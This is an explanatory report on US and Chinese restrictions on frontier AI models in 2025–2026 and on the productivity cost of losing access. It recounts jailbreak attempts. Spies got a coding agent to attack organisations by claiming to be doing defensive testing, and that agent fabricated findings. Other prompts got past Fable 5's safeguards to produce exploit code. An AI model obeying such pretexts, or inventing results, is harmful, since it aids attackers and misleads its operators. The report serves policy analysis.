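# Restricting access to advanced AI: economic competitiveness against strategic control

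## What is being restricted and why the two aims conflict

Restrictions on access to advanced AI are government rules about who may obtain or use the most capable AI models and the hardware that runs them. These models, called frontier models, are the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Few countries have any. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats only the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power for such systems, as producers, and all other countries as dependent to some degree.

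The US government began by restricting chips in 2022. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models that customers were already using, but withdrew the order after 18 days. China proposed its own controls that October. Every such rule draws an access perimeter, the line between those who may use a model, capability or chip and those who may not. The line can depend on a person's nationality, as in the June 2026 order, or on where a company is headquartered, as in the US chip rules on China. Developers can also draw one by vetting their customers.

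### The four layers

A government can restrict chips, rented compute, model weights, or the use of a running model, and different companies control access at each layer.

The chips that train and run large models depend on a small number of companies. American companies such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes TSMC and ASML as chokepoints that give their home countries bargaining power. Ordinary export law suits chips well because they are physical goods that cross borders. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers that law and describes its rules as a way to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Once a chip has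 shipped, though, the seller has little control over who uses it.

Developers can rent compute, the processing capacity of AI chips used to train and run models, without owning the chips. The data-centre operator, often in a third country, controls the rented compute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out compute, because the operator ships nothing to the customer. A November 2026 rule closed much of that gap for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

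Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. The first US attempt to control exports of weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered only the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule.

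The last layer a government can restrict is use of the model. A user sends a request through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another). The developer's computers, or those of a cloud company working with it, run the model and send back an answer without sending the weights. Requests don't pass through customs, so a government restricts use through the company that runs the service.

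### Why a hosted model can disappear and an open one cannot

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse requests, change the model, block some abilities, watch for abuse or close accounts. The June 2026 order showed how quickly a developer can withdraw access. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it cut off everyone.

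Developers who download an open-weight model have their own copy, which they can run on their own hardware, adapt to their own tasks and build into products (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), although they do not necessarily get the training data. By March 2026, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 100,000 derivatives, or modified versions, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). These would keep working even if Alibaba deleted the originals. A government can still forbid the next release, or forbid companies on its own territory to use the model, but it cannot recall existing copies. China's draft rules reflect this limit. They would require licences for exporting the weights of large new models but exempt whatever developers have already made public (ChinaTalk, 2026, *MOFCOM's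 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*).

The contrast between free weights and hosted models has limits. Running free weights still requires hardware. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an office computer holds in memory, so restrictions on chips and compute still limit how much anyone can do with the download. A competitor can also collect a hosted model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation, and cutting off access later does not undo the training.

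Restrictions on access to an AI capability tend to work only temporarily. Lead time is the number of months between a capability's first appearance and its availability to those the restrictions exclude, whether through an open-weight release, a rival's own research, distillation or theft. Its length is disputed and varies by capability.

### Two aims in one government

Strategic control is a government's ability to decide who can use a capability with military, intelligence or security value. In practice it means denying dangerous capabilities to rivals, and lately officials have worried most about cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it believed to be Chinese, had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the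 intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's findings by hand because it had fabricated some of them.

Later models are much better at this. British and American government testers reported in July 2026 that the strongest closed models broke through a simulated company network in six or seven attempts out of ten, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards, the filters and monitoring that normally stop a deployed model from helping with such tasks. Their results therefore measure what the models can do without those safeguards, which concerns governments that doubt the safeguards will hold.

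Competitiveness is the aim of keeping a country's economy and its AI companies ahead. It calls for wide use of AI at home, so that businesses and researchers benefit; sales abroad, which help pay for the next generation of models; and an open labour market, so that developers can hire whoever is best. The United States pursues this aim as openly as it pursues strategic control. An executive order of July 2025, discussed in an analysis from Fudan University, promotes the export of complete packages of American AI technology. Eleven months later, the same administration issued the order against Anthropic.

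The two aims came into conflict in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would help keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while the country continued to share the benefits with its partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling chips, but its argument does not depend on its motives. A government can withhold only what others lack, so strategic control requires a technological lead. Maintaining that lead takes money, and some of that money comes from the customers whom a restriction shuts out.

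The opposing argument is that selling the best models gives the lead away, because rivals can copy or distill whatever is on sale. Chicago Policy Review tries to reconcile the two by splitting the market. It argues that the government should encourage wide sales below the frontier, because they spread American standards and earn money for further research, but should keep access to frontier models controlled and revocable. I think most readers of the evidence would agree that this split correctly identifies where the conflict lies, but it does not resolve the conflict.

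 The frontier moves, so a government that follows this advice has to keep deciding which capabilities still belong behind the line.

### One skill, two users

A large bank may run modern programs on top of decades-old ones and want a model to find the flaws in all that code before a criminal does. Several American banks used Claude Mythos Preview for this in the spring of 2026, though Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of its skill at hacking. CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that the model found hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity and was especially good at chaining several minor ones into a serious one. It also reports that banks were patching in days what might once have waited for weeks. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports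 that the bank had taken on the consultants by October to work through the repairs.

A thief could use the same list of flaws to plan an attack, and could combine several minor flaws to break into a bank. A developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack systems while keeping its ability to defend them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not train Mythos specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Software companies are paying for those same improvements.

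The wording of a request also doesn't reveal who is asking. The spies of 2025 got the model to help by telling it that it was doing defensive security testing. By Anthropic's account, the June 2026 order arose from the same ambiguity. The company understood the government to be concerned about a way around the safeguards of its Fable 5 model that consisted essentially of asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders rely on this ability every day. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and it said the letter gave no details against which to check the claim. Still, the government's worry makes sense in principle, because a safeguard that allows every request to fix code will also allow such requests from attackers.

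If a bank and a thief could make the same request, the remaining option is to vet the user. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to the partners in its Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, and to about 40 other organisations. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

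The case for his view is that the lead time lets defenders make repairs before attackers have an equally good tool. That helps only if defenders use the time, and when Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the serious flaws it had found. Smaller banks had no direct access and relied on what the big ones passed on. A consultant pointed out in iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* that many banks buy their software from the same vendors, so a bank outside the perimeter may well have the same flaws as a bank inside it. The perimeter protects the small bank from attackers with the best tool, but the bank has to make its repairs without that tool before the perimeter fails.

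### Line of events, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: The United States released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment for China, the starting point given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- 17 October 2023: The Bureau reinforced those controls with two further rules.
- 13 January 2025: The Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models.
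- May 2025: The Bureau said that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported.
- 23 July 2025: An executive order made the export of American AI packages a federal policy.
- 13 November 2025: Anthropic disclosed the largely automated espionage campaign.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations.
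- 2 June 2026: An executive order created a voluntary federal security review of frontier models before their release.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, reported.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.
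- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and promised the full weights by 27 July.
- 16 October 2026: China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but left out access through APIs, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.
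- 19 November 2026: The Bureau issued its rule on remote access to computing power and formally removed the Diffusion Rule, by the dating in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

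## How governments restrict access to models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models within two weeks. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence and asked OpenAI to hold a model back. China followed in October with a draft list of controlled AI technologies that would bind every exporter in the country. The type of restriction determines who can see the rule, how fast it takes effect and whether anyone can challenge it.

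### The voluntary review of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until about 1 August, to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers within the same 60 days.

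A developer that joins can ask whether a model under development crosses the threshold. It can work with officials to choose trusted partners, the approved organisations that receive the model before the public does, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to those partners. The order also instructs the Homeland Security Department to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

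Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits only what the order itself authorises, and another clause preserves every power that departments already held under other laws. Developers could easily have read the order as a promise that the government would not require licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department, which the order mentions only as a body to consult, used one of its existing powers.

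### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Both differ from Claude Mythos Preview, the April model that American banks had been using since the spring. Secondary accounts often confuse the three, and one legal analysis on Mondaq calls Claude Mythos Preview "Mythos 5".

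Before the launch, Anthropic had cooperated much as the executive order set out. By Anthropic's account, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total looking for jailbreaks in Fable 5. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to find narrower ones.

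On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed an individually validated licence, which the department grants case by case, before it could give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

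That silence makes the government's account hard to reconstruct. According to public reporting summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and that this gave access to its unrestricted hacking abilities. These included finding previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and writing working code to exploit them.

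Anthropic described a far smaller problem. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already public. Its account on 30 June was more detailed and slightly less favourable to the company. Anthropic said the report had come from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells its models. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

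Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

If that is right, the order did not keep the ability in the Amazon report from anyone, since a foreign attacker could have got it from a competitor's model that same evening. But the comparison covers only the flaws in one report, and a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5 would outperform the others. Anthropic, which has a stake because the order affected it, says that the technique exposed no such advanced ability. It also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily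 strong.

### Why everyone lost access, and how it came back

Lutnick's order separated users by nationality, which Anthropic had no way to check in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian working in Chicago (and Anthropic's own foreign staff) but not an American travelling in Paris. The government gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the Mondaq analysis that misnames the April model. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, they ended just before 7 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic switched off both models for all users and left its other models running.

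In response to the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an attached Annex A. The list included more than 100 organisations, all American, among them major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some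 US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement and that the remaining restrictions stayed in force.

Commerce cleared Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The department may have been judging recipients more than models, because it could check a list of 100 institutions but not the general public. That approach suits strategic control, but it means the public version, which most businesses use, comes back last.

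Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, first on its own services and then on the big cloud platforms. The restored model included a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained with the government's help to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

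Anthropic also made commitments beyond what the voluntary framework required. It promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the evaluators. It also promised computing capacity for government tests and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. After the licence requirement ended, not all earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access at once. On 30 June a set of American organisations had the model, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners.

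### Is using a model an export?

The 12 June order was an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for named exports. Export rules normally apply to everyone and are published before they take effect, but an is-informed letter binds its recipient at once. The Bureau had used such letters before, including for Nvidia's sales to China in 2025. According to the Mondaq analysis that gives the 90-minute deadline, the June 2026 order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

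Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, allows the Bureau to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

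The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, under which American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in California. Engineering firms have long had to consider this when showing controlled designs to foreign staff. Lutnick's letter extended the idea to anyone typing a question into Fable 5.

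That extension depends on two claims that Mayer Brown calls novel. One is that an AI model counts as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a jet engine qualify, but Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 had avoided this difficulty by controlling model weights. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with this kind of model in mind.

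A government lawyer could argue that a model able to write working attack code supplies the information needed to make a cyberweapon. Mayer Brown allows for a narrow reading like this, in which the Bureau was trying to control the models' offensive outputs and not AI models in general. That reading fits the concern about hacking better than it fits a ban on all use of the model by foreigners, including for tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

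The other claim is that remote use of a model is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that providing cloud software to a customer abroad was not an export as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Companies based their compliance on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the change as a move from controlling transfers of sensitive technology to controlling mere usage.

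Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access, and reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau did not yet have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already hold. An agency can change its position, but this change reached one company by letter on a Friday evening, whereas the Bureau's November rule on remote access to rented computing power was a published regulation.

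Another objection is that the provision on military intelligence names particular countries, yet the order applied equally to a Chinese officer and a Canadian paralegal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities are a factual basis for concern about hostile intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

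On 18 June four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, objected to the procedure in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They also wanted to know whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model before ordering it to, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Anthropic later answered the last question based on its own tests. The members set a deadline of 26 June for a reply, the same day as Lutnick's second letter.

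Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. Anthropic, which had publicly called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, chose to negotiate instead of suing. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, which may leave the court little to decide in Legion's case.

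If no court rules on the theory, the government could use it again for the next model, and for products other than chatbots. On Mayer Brown's broad reading, a company could need a licence to sell an AI security product to foreigners through the cloud, or to let a foreign engineer maintain its AI systems in the United States. As a more orderly alternative, the firm suggests that the Bureau could publish a temporary control in category 0Y521, a holding category in its control list, and state the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know before release whether a model was likely to concern the Bureau.

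### GPT-5.6 and restriction by request

On 26 June, the day Lutnick wrote his second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and limited the release at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the best route to wider availability in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

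It is less clear who chose the partners. The analysis on Mondaq describes them as approved organisations, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government of their participation. Under the executive order, developers and officials would choose early recipients together. The GPT-5.6 release looks like an early version of that arrangement, before the departments had finished designing it.

A request has advantages for both sides. OpenAI avoided the sudden shutdown that Anthropic had suffered, and its users didn't lose a model they relied on. The government kept access narrow without having to defend a legal theory. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, so it had good reason to agree. The Mondaq analysis puts "voluntary" in quotation marks for this reason, and describes the framework as resting on the threat of immediate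 export controls.

Outsiders also lose a way to contest restrictions. An order can end up in court, as Legion showed, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 has no order to challenge. The customer can't sue under the executive order either, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The framework was supposed to make such decisions more regular, but when the Mondaq article was written, after the controls on Anthropic had ended, the government had not yet published its procedures, standards or definitions. Even a finished framework would leave developers partly uninformed, because the test that determines which models it covers is classified and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

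### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which sets out the country's thresholds. It contains a proposal and a separate rule that applied from the same day.

The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The Beijing law firm JT&N counts 6 of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

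For the most capable models, the draft would restrict the weights along with other core technology such as source code and architecture. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests, which the law firm Akin sets out in English in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- **Training compute:** the developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train the model.
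- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** the model is among the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

No Chinese training run has reached the compute threshold of 10^26 operations so far. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. American officials used the same figure in a 2023 executive order and again in the Diffusion Rule, but Chinese developers have less compute.

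The size test matters more, because four Chinese models since mid-2024 have crossed its threshold of 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Many Chinese developers save compute with mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of a very large model for each task. Counting parameters therefore identifies large models that were trained with relatively little compute. ChinaTalk points out that developers choose the number of parameters and could avoid the test by staying just below 2 trillion.

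The ranking test is the hardest to predict. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but names none, and rankings often disagree. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, training efficiency or worldwide usage, so a cheap and popular model might need a licence even if it is nowhere near the frontier. The test's advantage over the other two is that it moves with the frontier, whereas fixed numbers go out of date. For the fixed numbers, the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a copy of the official questions and answers on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

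The draft would also control some models because of their training data, whatever the models' size. It would prohibit exports of models that companies train on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and offer as services. It would restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the class below. JT&N notes an exception for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if they meet further conditions. The firm also warns that the rule can apply when a company sends model weights abroad, even if the data never leaves China.

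The draft also addresses the problem behind the Fable 5 dispute, which is that the same skill is useful to both attackers and defenders. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and require a licence for AI that helps to find vulnerabilities. The draft therefore treats attack and defence separately, although a model that finds flaws well can often exploit them too.

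On the use of a hosted model, China came down on the opposite side from Lutnick. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it, as its reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) wrote in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Answering a foreign user's request does not move it. The consequences for a restricted model depend on how it reaches the user:

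| Route to the foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Full installation on computers abroad | Licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence, almost immediate according to the ministry |
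| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

Each government's approach matches how its companies do business. The leading American models are closed, so Washington could keep foreigners out only by controlling use. Chinese developers publish weights and also sell access through APIs. Beijing's draft protects API sales, which keep the technology in China, and requires companies to report releases of weights, which give the technology away. The draft would not stop those releases if the ministry grants automatic licences as readily as it promises. The spokesperson addressed hosted use only for restricted models, so it is unclear how the ministry would treat an API for a prohibited model.

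The catalogue is still a draft, but companies must already register before they export any technology it lists. The requirement took effect on 16 October and covers exports that were under way that day. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the rule covers them. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration scheme, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license.

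The trigger for changes of ownership follows Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. ChinaTalk expects that under the new rules a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

Early signs suggest that registration does not delay companies much. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The information covers only two companies and came from a social media account of the state broadcaster, which had an incentive to publicise a smooth start.

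On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the catalogue changes as a proposal (*China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). Chinese developers already have to register, but JT&N warns them not to treat the promised exemptions and automatic licences as in force until the ministry publishes the final catalogue.

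## What users lose when access stops

When a government cuts off a model, the model's users fall back on the best substitute they can still reach, and they lose the difference between the two. In June 2026, a programmer who lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening could keep working that night with Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available. If the government had blocked every model, the programmer would have gone back to search engines, colleagues and writing code by hand.

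Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured both the gap between having AI and having none, and the gap between newer and older models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 models or no AI, and paid a fixed sum per acceptable task, so faster workers earned more per minute. People with a model earned 81% more per minute than people without one. The differences between models were much smaller, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8%.

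A worker who produces 1.81 times as much with AI loses about 45% of that output when all AI disappears, compared with about 8% when the worker has to return to a model from a year earlier. By this estimate, losing every model reduces output more than five times as much as losing a year of progress.

Both numbers are for models used through a chat window. The models in Merali's experiment could not edit files or run programs as today's agents do, so the experiment may understate what current models add.

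### Working without any model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up all language models for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The diaries show that output fell in several ways. Some participants took longer over each task, and one worked overtime to make up for it. Others lowered their standards, such as a student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Participants also dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended.

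Participants also reported benefits. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt that the result was their own. The study had only ten participants, six of them students, and the researchers chose people who depended on the tools. It helps explain how losing access affects users, but it doesn't show how common or severe those effects are.

Losing access to an AI tool matters less if the tool's benefit fades as the novelty wears off. Earlier research on the coding tool Cursor found that its boost to open-source developers faded within a few months. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared the finished code changes of Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in January 2026 with those of colleagues who had never used either tool. The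 adopters' gain was still there at the end of April. This suggests that losing all coding agents would still reduce engineers' output after months of use, though Microsoft sells one of the two tools and the engineers who adopted early may differ from those who did not.

### History: Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

The best evidence from a real cutoff is more than three years old. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI collected personal data for training. It lifted the ban in late April. Italian users lost the tool overnight while users in neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the ban. ChatGPT was then less than five months old, and programmers used it by copying answers from a chatbot.

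Several teams used data from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, which records the time of every public action. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered.

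The 50% drop was in releases, meaning finished versions of a program that others can install. A developer published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and their total activity on GitHub did not change. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost time getting around the ban, because Italian use of tools for evading internet blocks rose immediately.

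In June 2024 the two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain as a comparison country. Instead of relying on releases, they recorded whether a user did any productive work on a given day, how many problems the user resolved, and what share of the user's proposed code changes the project's owners accepted. They also split users by experience, counting anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

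On average the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italian users resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes, but the effect shrank over the following days. Experienced users worked much as before, but did slightly fewer routine tasks such as fixing bugs.

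Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners had been losing time because they could not recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may have just been a distraction.

The headline result seems to have changed mostly because the measure changed, since neither paper found a significant change in overall activity. The papers still conflict somewhat. In 2023 the users with the fewest followers, whom the authors thought might be less skilled, did worse without ChatGPT, whereas in 2024 the users with the newest accounts did better. Follower count and account age are both rough substitutes for skill, and neither paper shows which is better.

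Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over a longer period in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut code production, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. It also cut developers' use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, developers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

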